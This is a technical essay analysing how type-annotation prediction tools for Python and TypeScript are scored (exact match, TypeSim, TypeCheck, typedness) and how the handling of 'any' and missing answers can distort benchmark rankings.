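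Typilus does not seem to have gained much from this. Its exact match is 54.6%, its neutral score 56.3% and its base match 64.1%. If answers like `List[Any]` accounted for most of the 9.5 points between exact and base match, they would have raised the neutral score by a similar amount, so most of those points must come from wrong type arguments. This inference is somewhat uncertain because two of the nine models in the comparison have a neutral score below their exact match, which the definition should not allow.

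### When the programmer wrote any

Some human annotations are `any`, sometimes for good reason, and an evaluation must either keep or drop the sites where they occur. Let *a* be the share of sites where the ground truth is `any`. Let *p* be the share of the other sites that a model gets right, and *q* the share of the `any` sites where the model also answers `any`.

- If the evaluation keeps the sites, the model scores (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*.
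- If it drops them, the model scores *p*.

The baseline that always answers `any` has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so it scores *a* when the evaluation keeps the sites annotated `any` and zero when it drops them. A model that never answers `any` has *q* = 0, so keeping those sites lowers its score from *p* to (1 − *a*)*p*. The loss is *ap*, which is at most *a*.

Dropping the sites that humans annotated as `any` can reverse a ranking. Suppose these are 10% of all annotated sites. Model A never predicts `any` and gets 70% of the other sites right. Model B gets every `any` site right and 65% of the others. A leads by 70% to 65% if the `any` sites are dropped, but B leads by 68.5% to 63% if they are kept.

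Dropping sites labeled `any` also changes what a model should answer when it is unsure. For example, a model might estimate a 60% chance that the programmer annotated a parameter as `any`, a 5% chance of `string`, and a smaller chance of each other type. Its best answer is `any` if the evaluation keeps `any` labels, but `string` if it drops them. An evaluation that drops them doesn't penalize an over-precise guess where the programmer wrote `any`, so only the chances of the specific types matter.

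Such a guess can break real code. Yee and Guha's function `function f(x) { return x+x; }` is called once with a number and once with a string. The union `number | string` causes an error inside the function, so `any` is the only annotation that passes. If a model predicts `number`, the second call breaks, but a benchmark that excludes this annotation site does not count the mistake.

Most evaluations drop these sites:

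| System and source | Ground truth | Treatment of `any` labels | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaNet, Wei and colleagues | Programmers' annotations | Drops them | Type arguments, all detail of function types |
| Typilus, Allamanis and colleagues | Programmers' annotations and pytype's inferences | Drops them, and `None` | None under exact match |
| DiverseTyper, Jesse and colleagues | Programmers' annotations | Drops them | |
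| TypeWeaver, Yee and Guha | Human-written declaration files | Skips them | Modifiers such as `readonly` |
| TypeT5, full accuracy, Wei and colleagues | Programmers' annotations | Keeps them | Alternative spellings of a type |
| TypeT5, adjusted accuracy, Wei and colleagues | Programmers' annotations | Drops them, and `None` | Also module names, outermost `Optional` and `Final` |
| Typify, Aman and colleagues | Existing annotations, plus Pyre's inferences in one of two datasets | Drops them, and `None` | None under exact match |

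LambdaNet used the compiler to add labels to its training data and excluded `any` because the compiler assigns it when inference fails. Keeping those labels would have taught the model to copy the compiler's failures. The LambdaNet paper attributes the same methodology to DeepTyper, though it may be referring only to DeepTyper's use of hand-written annotations at test time. Aman and colleagues exclude `Any` and `None` because they consider them uninformative. That is fair for `Any`, but a programmer learns from `None` that a function returns nothing.

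TypeT5's two accuracy measures give some idea of the effect. On the larger test set, switching from full accuracy to adjusted accuracy, which leaves out `Any` and `None` labels, raises TypeT5's score from 71.9% to 73.0% but lowers HiTyper's from 42.5% to 42.0%. The other adjustments, such as ignoring `Optional`, can only turn misses into matches, so HiTyper must have done better on the removed labels than on the rest. I suspect this is due more to `None` than to `Any`, because a function with no return statement always returns `None`.

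### Wrong labels, common types and annotations that clash

Exact match rejects some answers that mean the same as the ground truth, such as a union with its members in a different order. Before comparing types, the TypeT5 evaluation sorts the members of each union, rewrites `Optional[int]` as `Union[int, None]` and treats `List[Any]` as `List`. Other cases are harder to normalise. Jesse and colleagues describe the annotation `CodeSandboxLanguage`, a project's own name for a type that resolves to a string. An answer of `string` would describe the values correctly but still count as a miss. Base match, oddly, accepts `Dict[Any, Any]` for `Dict[str, int]` but rejects `Mapping[str, int]`, which has the right contents and is only slightly broader than a dictionary.

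Human annotations can also be wrong. The code of fairseq, a machine-learning library, declared three tensor dimensions as `float`. Typilus predicted `int` with 99.8% confidence, and the maintainers accepted the correction. An agreement score would have counted all three predictions as errors. Allamanis and colleagues explain that mistakes like this survive because a type checker can rule out very little when a function calls unannotated code.

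Other annotations start out right and go out of date. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in the build tool Meson whose author changed it to return two values instead of three. More than two years later, the annotation still listed three. The paper reports 25 outdated annotations in ten popular projects, and developers confirmed 20 of its tool's proposed corrections. The TypeT5 paper gives a rough measure of the same problem by running mypy on human-annotated code. Mypy reported 0.019 relevant errors per annotation in one test set and 0.045 in the other, which was built for the quality of its annotations.

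An average over all sites depends more on common types than on rare ones. In Typilus's data, ten types make up about half of the annotations. Typilus's exact match is 77.2% for types that occur at least 100 times and 22.5% for rarer types. A version of the network that chooses from a fixed list of types scores 74.5% and 5.9%. Typilus is therefore right nearly four times as often on rare types, but only about 1.2 times as often overall (54.6% against 46.1%). Rare types include many of the classes that a project defines for itself. According to Jesse and colleagues, the TypeScript model TypeBert could do no better than `any` for a class outside its list of 40,000 types.

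Agreement metrics also score each annotation separately, so they do not test whether annotations are consistent with each other. Wei and colleagues give the example of an assignment `x = y` in which each variable is equally likely to be a string or an integer. A model that gives both variables the same type and a model that picks each type independently both get half of the annotations right on average, but the second model's types conflict half of the time.

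One trained TypeT5 model showed a similar pattern in practice when run in two ways. Predicting each function or variable independently gave an accuracy of 71.7% and 6,876 type errors. Making two passes through the project, with earlier predictions visible to later ones, raised accuracy to 73.0% and cut errors by 26%, to 5,087. Clashes between predictions may also have contributed to LambdaNet's low pass rates.

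### Sites with no answer

Some tools give no answer at difficult sites. If an evaluation divides the correct answers by the number of answers, a tool can raise its score by answering only the easy sites. To prevent this, Xue and colleagues report both precision, the share of a tool's answers that exactly match the ground truth, and recall, the share of sites where it gives an answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all sites that the tool gets right, which is what recall more often means.

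They tested TypeUp, a language-model tool that updates an annotation after the surrounding code changes, and five tools that infer types from the code alone. TIGER generates candidate types and ranks them, and TypeGen prompts a large language model. The results for 500 sites were:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeUp | 0.761 | 0.944 | 359 |
| TypeGen | 0.682 | 0.742 | 253 |
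| Pytype | 0.600 | 0.110 | 33 |
| TIGER | 0.356 | 1.00 | 178 |
| HiTyper | 0.256 | 0.374 | 48 |
| Type4Py | 0.071 | 0.754 | 27 |

Pytype has the third-highest precision, but it gave a type for only 55 of the 500 sites. TIGER gave a type for every site and got more than five times as many right as Pytype did.

Recall in this sense depends on whether `Any` counts as an answer. If it does, the all-`any` baseline has perfect recall. If it doesn't, a tool can protect its precision by writing `Any` whenever it is unsure. The share of all sites answered correctly is the same under either rule, as long as the ground truth contains no `Any`.

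In the TypeT5 comparison, whether HiTyper beats Type4Py depends on which sites are counted. HiTyper answered about 67% of the sites, and Wei and colleagues scored it only on those. Its adjusted accuracy was 42.0%, against 34.5% for Type4Py. If the unanswered sites counted as misses, HiTyper would score roughly 28%, below Type4Py.

Abstaining can still be useful to a programmer. When Typilus predicts types only for the 60% of symbols where it is most confident, about 95% of its predictions are type neutral, compared with 56.3% when it predicts a type for every symbol. Since 95% of 60% is 57% of all symbols, abstaining removes most of the wrong predictions and almost none of the correct ones.

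### How current tools are scored

Aman and colleagues' evaluation of Typify is typical of current practice. It reports exact and base match at top-1, top-3 and top-5, drops `Any` and `None` labels, and divides by all the remaining annotations, so a missing answer counts as a miss. The main dataset, ManyTypes4Py, is a benchmark of annotated Python projects. The second consists of code from the projects that Allamanis and colleagues collected for Typilus. The top-1 percentages are:

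| Tool | ManyTypes4Py, exact | ManyTypes4Py, base | Typilus data, exact | Typilus data, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTyper with Type4Py | 65.8 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Typify | 55.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Type4Py | 51.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| HiTyper, static analysis only | 44.2 | 49.9 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Pyre Infer | 10.4 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 12.9 |

On the Typilus data, Type4Py is ahead of Typify by 0.1 points under exact match but behind by 3.4 under base match. Typify gains the most from base match on both datasets. One possible reason is that when it sees `items = []`, it records `list[Any]` and replaces `Any` only when it finds out what the program puts in the list. Base match gives full credit either way. The gap between Typify's exact and base scores is largest for variables in the Typilus data, where it scores 18.5% exact and 55.3% base, although that category has only 2,076 sites.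 The scores do not show how many of the extra matches contain `Any` and how many have a wrong element type.

The metrics are easy to mix up. The April paper reports a 69.4% exact match for function arguments on the Typilus data when Typify uses Type4Py as a fallback. A November paper on the same tool, *Typify* (Aman, Aman and colleagues, 2026), lists 69.4% as the base match and 65.4% as the exact match. The April results also show Typify's exact match for variables falling from 18.5% at top-1 to 18.1% at top-3, which cannot happen if the top-3 list includes the first guess.

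The November paper describes Typify with Type4Py as a new state of the art. On ManyTypes4Py, the combination has an exact match of 75.0% for variables, 60.0% for arguments and 48.0% for function results. In *TIGER*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had reported an overall exact match of 86.2% and a base match of 92.3% on 10,000 sites from the same benchmark. These figures do not show which tool is better, because Type4Py, tested in both evaluations, has an exact match of 76.9% in TIGER's and 51.2% in Typify's.

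In the TypeT5 evaluation, which uses a selection of ManyTypes4Py projects, Type4Py scores 34.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute this low score to their test leaving out local variables and types inferred by a checker, many of which are easy. Type4Py's original evaluation included both. Function parameters and results make up 87% of the labels in the TypeT5 test, compared with 18% in the original. The same explanation cannot account for the 26-point gap between the TIGER and Typify evaluations, since local variables make up about 70% of the sites in both.

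TIGER's own score varies even more. Its exact match is 35.6% on the 500 sites in the TypeUp test. About 71% of the annotations in TypeUp are types that a project or library defines, compared with about 20% in ManyTypes4Py, but this difference explains little of the drop. TIGER would still score about 82% if its ManyTypes4Py scores for built-in, parameterised and user-defined types were weighted by the TypeUp proportions.

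## Do similarity scores and repository-wide error counts change the incentive?

Agreement scores give `any` almost no credit but ignore whether annotations fit together, while pass rates roughly check that fit but reward `any`. *TYPYBENCH* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on Python with one score of each kind. TypeSim measures how similar a predicted type is to the human one, from 0 to 1. TypeCheck counts selected type errors across a whole repository after annotation, so lower is better. The all-any baseline gets almost nothing on TypeSim, so it can't do well on both scores. A model can still gain by using `Any` where it would otherwise guess wrong, because this lowers TypeSim very little and can reduce the TypeCheck error count.

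### Fifty repositories without their types

The benchmark, TypyBench, consists of 50 Python repositories. To qualify, a repository needed at least 30 Python files, annotations on at least half of its functions and a valid mypy configuration. Dong and colleagues ranked the qualifying repositories by annotation coverage, popularity and type complexity, and kept the top 50. They then deleted the annotations, along with any types mentioned in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions.

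A model receives one file at a time and returns a stub file, which lists the file's functions and variables with their types but leaves out the code:

```python
def greet(name: str) -> str: ...
```

The missing rate is the share of sites for which the model's output contains no usable prediction. The researchers ran nine models from 2024, six through commercial services and three small ones on their own machines.

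### How much credit TypeSim gives Any

For two plain types t and t′, TypeSim divides the number of operations they share by the number they have between them:

s(t, t′) = |attrs(t) ∩ attrs(t′)| / |attrs(t) ∪ attrs(t′)|

Here attrs(t) is the set of methods and operations that t supports, excluding those that every Python object has. `int` and `float` score 0.6, while `int` and `str` score 0.06.

For types with arguments, such as `list[int]`, the score is an average:

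S(T, T′) = ½ (s(root, root′) + S_list(args, args′))

The root is the outermost type. S_list compares the arguments in order, adds up their scores and divides by the length of the longer list. `List` and `Sequence` score 0.7, and `int` and `float` score 0.6, so `List[int]` against `Sequence[float]` scores ½(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. If only one of the types has arguments, the score is half the root similarity, so a bare `List` scores 0.5 against `List[int]`. Dong and colleagues chose an average rather than a product because programmers often annotate only the container, and a product would score those annotations zero.

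To compare two unions, TypeSim pairs their members to maximize total similarity, then divides that total by the size of the larger union. For example, `Path | None` against `str | Path | None` scores 2/3.

The formulas do not define attrs(`Any`), but the paper's worked examples show how `Any` is scored. `list[Any] | None` against `list[str] | None` scores 0.75. The two `None` members match and contribute 1, so the two lists must contribute 0.5. The lists' roots also match, so ½(1 + S(`Any`, `str`)) = 0.5, and S(`Any`, `str`) must be zero. The other five examples that contain `Any` are consistent with it scoring 0 against a different type and 1 against itself.

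Applying the formulas to some simple cases gives these scores:

| Human annotation | Prediction | TypeSim |
|---|---|---|
| `str` | `Any` | 0 |
| `str` | `int` | 0.06 |
| `list[str]` | `Any` | 0 |
| `list[str]` | `list[Any]` | 0.5 |
| `list[str]` | `list[int]` | 0.53 |
| `Optional[str]` | `Optional[Any]` | 0.5 |
| `dict[str, int]` | `dict[str, Any]` | 0.75 |
| `list[list[str]]` | `list[list[Any]]` | 0.75 |

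Under TypeSim, a wrong specific guess never scores below `Any`, so the metric on its own encourages guessing, as exact match does. But TypeSim gives partial credit for containers, so `list[Any]` gets half a point when the programmer wrote `list[str]`. Exact match gives it no credit, and base match gives it full credit. TypeSim is also symmetric, so a model that writes `list[str]` loses half a point if the programmer wrote `list[Any]`.

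TypeSim's penalty for an innermost `Any` halves with each level of nesting. A list type with d levels scores 1 − 1/2^(d−1) if everything but the innermost type is right, or 0.94 for five levels. Averaged over the nine models, exact match falls from 0.70 for one-level types to 0.21 for five-level types, while TypeSim falls only from 0.73 to 0.60. Dong and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that TypeSim recognises valid predictions that exact match rejects. That may explain some of the gap, but deep types would also score well with `Any` as the innermost type.

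A predictor that got every outermost type right but wrote `Any` for every type argument would average about 0.8 (leaving aside some unions), which is also the best score any tested model achieved. The average annotation in the benchmark is about 1.4 levels deep, so at most about 40% of annotations have more than one level, and the predictor would lose half a point on each of those.

The code behind the published scores does not quite follow the formulas. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2025) describe the original implementation, which they replaced with their own, in *Getting Python Types Right with RIGHTTYPER*. The original code took its types from mypy, including types that mypy had inferred without an annotation. Where mypy could not determine a type, for example because a library had no annotations, the type became `Any`, which can raise or lower a score. The code also compared only the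 operations that a class declares directly, so a class and its parent could score zero. At least one published value is hard to derive from the formula. The published score for `Iterable` and `Sequence` is 0.92, but `Iterable` has one operation and `Sequence` has at least four, which gives 0.25 at most.

### What TypeCheck counts

TypeCheck is the number of mypy errors with one of five codes:

- `attr-defined`: the code uses an attribute that the type or module does not have.
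- `union-attr`: the code uses an attribute that some member of a union does not have.
- `assignment`: a value does not fit the variable it goes into.
- `arg-type`: an argument does not fit the parameter.
- `index`: the code indexes a value in a way its type does not allow.

A well-placed `Any` can remove errors of all five kinds. Dong and colleagues also give incompatible return types as an example of the errors they count, but mypy reports those as `return-value`, which is not on their list. If the list is right, a function annotated as returning a string may return a number without adding to the score. Mypy reports an undefined type name as `name-defined`, which is also not on the list, and then treats the type as `Any`. A model could therefore lower its TypeCheck score by inventing a class name.

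How the model compares with the programmers depends heavily on which errors are counted. The README of plasma-umass' *TypyBench*, a fork of the benchmark's repository, contains a sample result for a project called agents, with 71 errors under the human annotations and 339 under the predicted ones, about five times as many. In the paper, the same project has 6 errors under the human annotations and 202 under GPT-4o's, about 34 times as many. The predictions are probably the same, since the similarity scores and missing rate in the sample match GPT-4o's. The counts may differ because the sample includes every mypy error.

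### Fewer answers, fewer errors

The scores are averages over repositories. TypeCheck covers only 47 of the 50, because mypy was too slow on three.

| Model | TypeCheck | TypeSim | TypeSim at answered sites | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 127.1 | 0.788 | 0.893 | 11.9% |
| Human annotations | 141.8 | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 187.5 | 0.363 | 0.731 | 50.8% |
| Grok-2 | 190.1 | 0.787 | 0.903 | 12.9% |
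| DeepSeek-V3 | 214.6 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 310.6 | 0.789 | 0.893 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 328.7 | 0.754 | 0.907 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 366.0 | 0.804 | 0.893 | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 411.0 | 0.604 | 0.787 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465.7 | 0.603 | 0.804 | 26.1% |

Llama-3-8B has the lowest TypeSim of the nine models but the second-lowest error count. It produced 187.5 errors per repository, compared with 465.7 for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, although its types were less similar to the human ones even at the sites it annotated. Missing annotations may explain the lower count, because Mypy treats them as `Any` and a clash usually needs two known types. Llama-3-8B annotated 49.2% of sites, and Llama-3.1-8B annotated 73.9%. If each had picked its sites at random, both ends of a possible clash would have annotations about 24% of the time for Llama-3-8B (0.492²) and 55% for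 Llama-3.1-8B (0.739²). That is a factor of 2.3, and the actual error counts differ by a factor of 2.5. This estimate is crude, since missing sites tend to cluster in files where the whole stub failed, but omission could plausibly account for most of the difference.

Omitting annotations does not always lower the error count. In FastAPI, a web framework, Llama-3-8B left out 92.8% of the sites and still produced 1,792 errors. The human annotations produced one error there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, with 12% missing, produced 137. A stub may have omitted classes that other files import, and each failed import can count as an `attr-defined` error. In the documentation tool Sphinx, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B omitted 95.9% of the sites and had 319 errors, while GPT-4o omitted 23.1% and had 1,668.

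TypeSim penalises omission by scoring a missing prediction as zero. DeepSeek-V2.5 has the highest score at sites where it makes a prediction, but the lowest overall score among the six larger models. Under the published formulas, a missing annotation and a bare `Any` lower a model's score by the same amount.

### Fewer errors than the programmers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's annotations averaged fewer errors per repository than the programmers' own, 127.1 against 141.8, but had more errors on 29 repositories. With the human annotations, half of the repositories have 24 errors or fewer, including eleven with none, while six account for about two thirds of the total. Gradio, a library for building web interfaces, has 846 errors with its human annotations and 150 with Claude's. Without Gradio, the averages are 126.5 for the programmers and 126.6 for Claude.

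In GHunt, a security tool, the human annotations produce 589 errors, while those from each of the nine models produce between 0 and 221. Since even the small models produce far fewer errors, the problem is probably in the human annotations.

None of this shows that Claude's types are better. Claude gave no usable prediction at about one site in eight, and each missing annotation can hide an error. A precise, correct annotation can also add to the error count by exposing a bug that a vaguer one would have hidden. TypeSim can't show whether Claude's types are better either, because it treats the human annotation as correct even where mypy reports it as an error.

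### Any in place of a doubtful guess

Dong and colleagues do not report how often each model wrote `Any`, but we can estimate a rough upper limit from TypeSim scores, because a bare `Any` scores zero wherever the programmer wrote a specific type. Claude's average of 0.788 is about 0.21 below the maximum, and missing predictions account for 0.12 of that gap. If an explicit `Any` does not count as missing, Claude wrote it in place of a specific type at no more than about 9% of sites. The true figure must be lower, because wrong guesses also reduced the score.

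Even a few percent could matter for TypeCheck. If a model gets 80 of 100 sites right and writes `int` where the programmer wrote `str` at the other 20, its TypeSim is 0.812. Replacing those 20 guesses with `Any` lowers TypeSim to 0.80 and removes every error the guesses caused. The model has to identify which guesses are doubtful, but it doesn't need the right answers.

This makes the comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini hard to interpret. They have the same TypeSim at answered sites and almost the same missing rate, yet GPT-4o-mini has more than twice as many errors. Claude's annotations may be more consistent with each other, or Claude may have written `Any` where GPT-4o-mini guessed wrong, and the published scores are compatible with both.

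An example from DB-GPT, a framework for database applications, does show that these models sometimes choose `Any` when a specific type is available. The human annotation of one method is

```python
def predict(self, query: str, candidates: List[str]) -> List[float]:
```

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote `query: Any, candidates: List[Any]`, which gives the three types in the signature an average TypeSim of 0.5. Both DeepSeek models, Grok-2 and the small Qwen model reproduced the human signature exactly. Llama-3-8B wrote `object`, `List[object]` and `object`. TypeSim treats `object` much like `Any`, because `object` has only the operations that every Python object has. TypeCheck favours `Any` over `object`, because mypy rejects most operations on an `object`.

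Dong and colleagues argue for reading the two scores together. The six larger models are within 0.05 of each other on TypeSim, but their TypeCheck scores range from 127 to 366, so the error count distinguishes models that the similarity score can't. The error count also roughly measures the work a developer would need to do to make the annotations useful. They conclude that similarity is already high and that research should turn to consistency across the repository.

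This argument seems right that the pair of scores is harder to game than either score alone, and that a predictor that answers `Any` everywhere would be obvious. Its conclusion is riskier, because a researcher who concentrates on lowering TypeCheck has more reason to let a model write `Any`, and the two scores don't determine how much similarity is worth giving up to remove an error.

### Giving the model the whole repository

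One way to make annotations fit together is to let the model see all the files at once. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on three repositories of fewer than 64,000 tokens:

| Repository | TypeSim, one file at a time | TypeSim, whole repository | TypeCheck, one file at a time | TypeCheck, whole repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gptme | 0.877 | 0.966 | 84 | 15 |
| private-gpt | 0.855 | 0.601 | 17 | 4 |
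| screenshot-to-code | 0.915 | 0.696 | 6 | 0 |

Errors fell in all three, and the researchers conclude that more context helps consistency. They suggest that TypeSim fell in two of them because the model struggled to find information in a long input or to produce all the predictions in the right format.

If formatting was the problem, missing annotations could also explain the fall in errors. The paper does not give missing rates for these runs. When GPT-4o worked file by file on private-gpt, its TypeSim at answered sites was 0.924. If its types were equally good with the whole repository in view, an overall score of 0.601 would mean about 35% of the annotations were missing. The same calculation gives 24% for screenshot-to-code. Only gptme, where both scores improved, provides clear evidence that context helped.

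### TypeSim without TypeCheck

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger use TypeSim to evaluate RightTyper, a tool that runs a Python program and derives annotations from the values it observes. On five real packages, RightTyper scores 77.2%, GPT-4o 72.6% and MonkeyType, an older tool that also derives annotations from running code, 57.5%. Pytype scores 19.8%. In an earlier version of the evaluation, which used only two packages, pylint and black, RightTyper scored 76.8% and GPT-4o 60.6%. RightTyper's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 16 points to less than 5 in the larger evaluation, so it seems to depend heavily on the choice of packages. On TypeEvalPy, a set of 153 short test programs, RightTyper scores 99.8% and GPT-4o 96.7%.

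These percentages are not comparable with TypyBench's scores, because Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger removed mypy from the calculation and changed how TypeSim matches `Any` and `object` inside other types. The second change was meant to better handle types like `dict[str, Any]`, which programmers often write to avoid something like `dict[str, int | str | list[str]]`. The researchers observe that GPT-4o often used `Any` where programmers had written more specific types, but they give no count. RightTyper also writes `Any`, for instance when a container holds more types than RightTyper allows in a union. Much of MonkeyType's deficit comes from missing answers, since it cannot annotate variables.

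They decided against TypeCheck because a tool that watches a program run cannot annotate functions that never run. They argue that mypy reports errors where annotated and unannotated code meet, even if the annotations are correct, so TypeCheck penalises incomplete coverage. The Llama results suggest that incomplete coverage more often improves the score. Also, the error mypy usually reports when an annotated function calls an unannotated one, `no-untyped-call`, is not among the five codes TypeCheck counts. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a count of all mypy errors.

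Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger also object to judging annotations by whether a checker accepts them, and for this they have a good example. A function `add(a, b)` returns `a + b`, and the program calls it once with two numbers and once with two strings. QuAC, a static inference tool, annotates it like this:

```python
def add(a: SupportsAdd, b: SupportsAdd) -> SupportsAdd:
    return a + b
```

`SupportsAdd` describes any value that has an addition operation. Mypy accepts both the function and the call `add(10, "bar")`, which crashes. `Any` does not appear in the annotation, but mypy uses it for the two missing type arguments of `SupportsAdd`. With MonkeyType's annotation, `float | str` for both parameters, mypy at least reports that it cannot add a float to a string. That error has the code `operator`, so TypeCheck would not count it.

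### Newer models on the same repositories

All nine models in the original study are about two years old or older, and researchers have since applied the benchmark to newer ones. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) uses 12 of the TypyBench projects, with 12,984 places to annotate, to test a tool that combines static analysis with a language model. The models include GPT-5.5, GLM-4.7 and Gemma 4. *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (2025) borrows the method for its own selection of repositories and measures TypeSim, exact match and consistency across each repository.

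That study also uses each project's latest release, which makes it less likely that a model saw the annotations during training. The 2024 models had an average TypeSim of 0.705 on repositories created before 2024 and 0.649 on later ones. Memorization may have helped them on the older repositories, although the later projects could also be harder.

*PastaLean* (2026), which describes a tool that translates Python into the proof language Lean, runs all fifty TypyBench repositories through its own version of the scorer. It describes the benchmark's scores as TypeSim, exact match and coverage. Reporting coverage makes it harder for a model to gain by omitting annotations, but the model can still get coverage credit for a difficult site by writing `Any` there.

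## Can a metric that penalises any repair a pass rate?

A score that penalises `any` can distinguish between two programs that both pass the type checker, and unlike TypeSim it needs no human annotations. *Type Prediction With Program Decomposition and Fill-in-the-Type Training* (Cassano, Yee and colleagues, 2023) proposed the most explicit such score, typedness, together with OpenTau, a tool that predicts TypeScript annotations. Typedness solves only part of the problem, because it has no effect when the more precise program has one more type error than the vaguer one, and it penalises several broad types little or not at all.

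### How typedness is calculated

Each type in the annotated program has a weight:

| Type | Weight |
|---|---|
| `unknown` | 1.0 |
| `any`, or a missing annotation | 0.5 |
| `Function` | 0.5 |
| `undefined` | 0.2 |
| `null` | 0.2 |
| Any other type | 0 |

The score is the average weight multiplied by 1000:

typedness = 1000 × (sum of the weights) / (number of types)

Lower scores are better. A program with only `unknown` scores 1000, one with only `any` scores 500, and one with only descriptive types such as `number` and `string[]` scores 0.

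The calculation uses only leaf types, the innermost types in an annotation. `Array<any>` has one leaf, `any`, so it receives the same penalty as a bare `any`. TypeSim, by contrast, gives partial credit for the container.

### Errors first, typedness second

OpenTau splits a file into nested blocks of code, such as functions and the functions inside them, and annotates the innermost blocks first. For each block, a language model proposes up to three sets of annotations. OpenTau combines these into candidate versions of the whole file and has the TypeScript compiler count the errors in each. It returns the candidate with the fewest errors and uses typedness only to break ties.

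The tie-break works well when the candidates have the same number of errors. In one example from Cassano and colleagues, a function returns another function that produces a string. One candidate declares the result as `Function` and another as `() => string`. Both pass, so a pass rate would treat them as equal, but OpenTau returns the second because its typedness is lower.

Suppose a file has 20 annotation sites and two candidates. The first has `any` at every site, no errors and a typedness of 500. The second has 20 specific types, one of which causes an error, and a typedness of 0. OpenTau's rule selects the first. Raising the weight of `any` would not change this, because the rule compares typedness only between candidates with the same number of errors. Most programmers would probably rather correct one annotation than write 20.

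A model is unlikely to propose `any` at all 20 sites, but the same thing can happen at a single site. If one candidate has `any` where another has a guess that causes an error, the candidate with `any` wins. That is often the right choice, because the guess may be wrong. But the error count doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from a correct one that conflicts with a mistake elsewhere.

Typedness also affects which candidates reach the final comparison. In the experiments, OpenTau kept at most 400 combinations of annotations for a block. Above that limit, it sorted the combinations by typedness and sampled mainly from those with the best scores. The compiler counts errors only in complete candidates, so OpenTau can discard a combination with a well-placed `any` that would have passed. For functions with no nested functions, exceeding the limit takes at least six functions side by side, because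 six functions with three candidates each give 729 combinations.

### Why unknown costs more than any

The two highest weights seem to be in the wrong order, because `unknown` is a top type and therefore safer than `any`, which turns off type checking. Cassano and colleagues don't explain the order, but they say they penalise annotations that "are trivial or cause type errors", and `unknown` often causes errors.

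Cassano, Yee and colleagues, in *OpenTau*, the tool's code repository, give an example. A function creates a set, adds numbers to it and later sums them:

```ts
const set = new Set();
// the function adds numbers to the set here
for (const i of set) res += i;
```

TypeScript infers `unknown` for the set's elements and rejects the addition. OpenTau annotates the set as `Set<number>`, which passes, as would `Set<any>`. Typedness is 1000 for `Set<unknown>`, 0 for `Set<number>` and 500 for `Set<any>`, which matches how useful they are in this function.

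The extra penalty for `unknown` is harder to defend once OpenTau has counted the errors. The final ranking compares typedness only between candidates with the same number of errors, and the published averages cover only files with none. Every `unknown` in those averages therefore caused no error, for instance because it annotates a parameter that a logging function only passes along. There, `unknown` is at least as good as `any`, since it would catch an unchecked operation added later. The higher weight makes more sense during the search, when OpenTau has not yet run the compiler and `unknown` is a sign that an error may follow.

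### What improved in the experiment

Cassano and colleagues tested OpenTau on 744 TypeScript files, totalling 77,628 lines, after removing the annotations. They used SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained one version on ordinary TypeScript code and another on a task they call fill-in-the-type, in which the missing code is always a type annotation. In the baseline runs, the model processed each file as a single block.

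| Configuration | Files that pass | Typedness | Type errors per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, single block | 245 (32.9%) | 200.7 | 4.7 |
| Fill-in-the-type training, single block | 297 (39.9%) | 200.9 | 5.2 |
| The same training, with decomposition | 274 (36.8%) | 168.4 | 3.7 |
| The same, with decomposition and usage comments | 353 (47.4%) | 154.6 | 3.3 |

Usage comments are comments that OpenTau inserts above a function to show the model how other code calls it.

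The pass rate rose by 14.5 points overall. Fill-in-the-type training added 7.0 points and left typedness unchanged. Decomposition alone improved typedness by 32.5 but lowered the pass rate by 3.1 points. The usage comments then added 10.6 points to the pass rate and improved typedness by another 13.8. Decomposition beats the baseline's pass rate only with the usage comments, although Cassano and colleagues write that it beats the baseline on every metric.

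The improvement in typedness may have little to do with better predictions. The baseline left variable declarations without annotations, which gave each one a weight of 0.5. OpenTau filled them in with types the compiler had inferred. The compiler infers that `i` is a number in `let i = 0` with or without the annotation `: number`, so the annotation gives the checker no new information, but it lowers the variable's weight from 0.5 to 0. If OpenTau filled in just 6.5% of all types this way, that would account for the whole 32.5-point improvement from decomposition.

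In one of the paper's own examples, a method called `toPoint`, the baseline predicted `number` for a parameter that is an array of numbers, and it also predicted the wrong return type. OpenTau got both right. Neither correction changes typedness, because all four types have weight 0. The baseline's version scores about 188 and OpenTau's scores 0 only because the baseline left three local variables without annotations.

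Cassano and colleagues also gave the fill-in-the-type model less surrounding code, which cut the pass rate from 39.9% to 33.3% and then to 23.9%, but the typedness score stayed between 200.7 and 201.2. Much of the typedness score probably depends on something the baselines share, such as their unannotated variables.

Averaging typedness over passing files creates another problem, because each configuration passes a different set of files. The best typedness in the experiment, 0.0, belongs to the worst configuration, in which the ordinary model ran without the parser that extracts a valid type from its output. Only one of the 50 files in that trial passed, and it happened to contain no penalised types. Comparing only the files that pass under both configurations would avoid this problem.

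### The all-any baseline on the same files

Cassano and colleagues kept only files that passed the type checker with their original annotations. The static gradual guarantee implies that, apart from exceptions in TypeScript's rules, these files should also pass with `any` at every site. The all-`any` baseline would therefore pass close to 100% of the 744 files, with a typedness of 500. OpenTau's best configuration passed 47.4%, with a typedness of 154.6.

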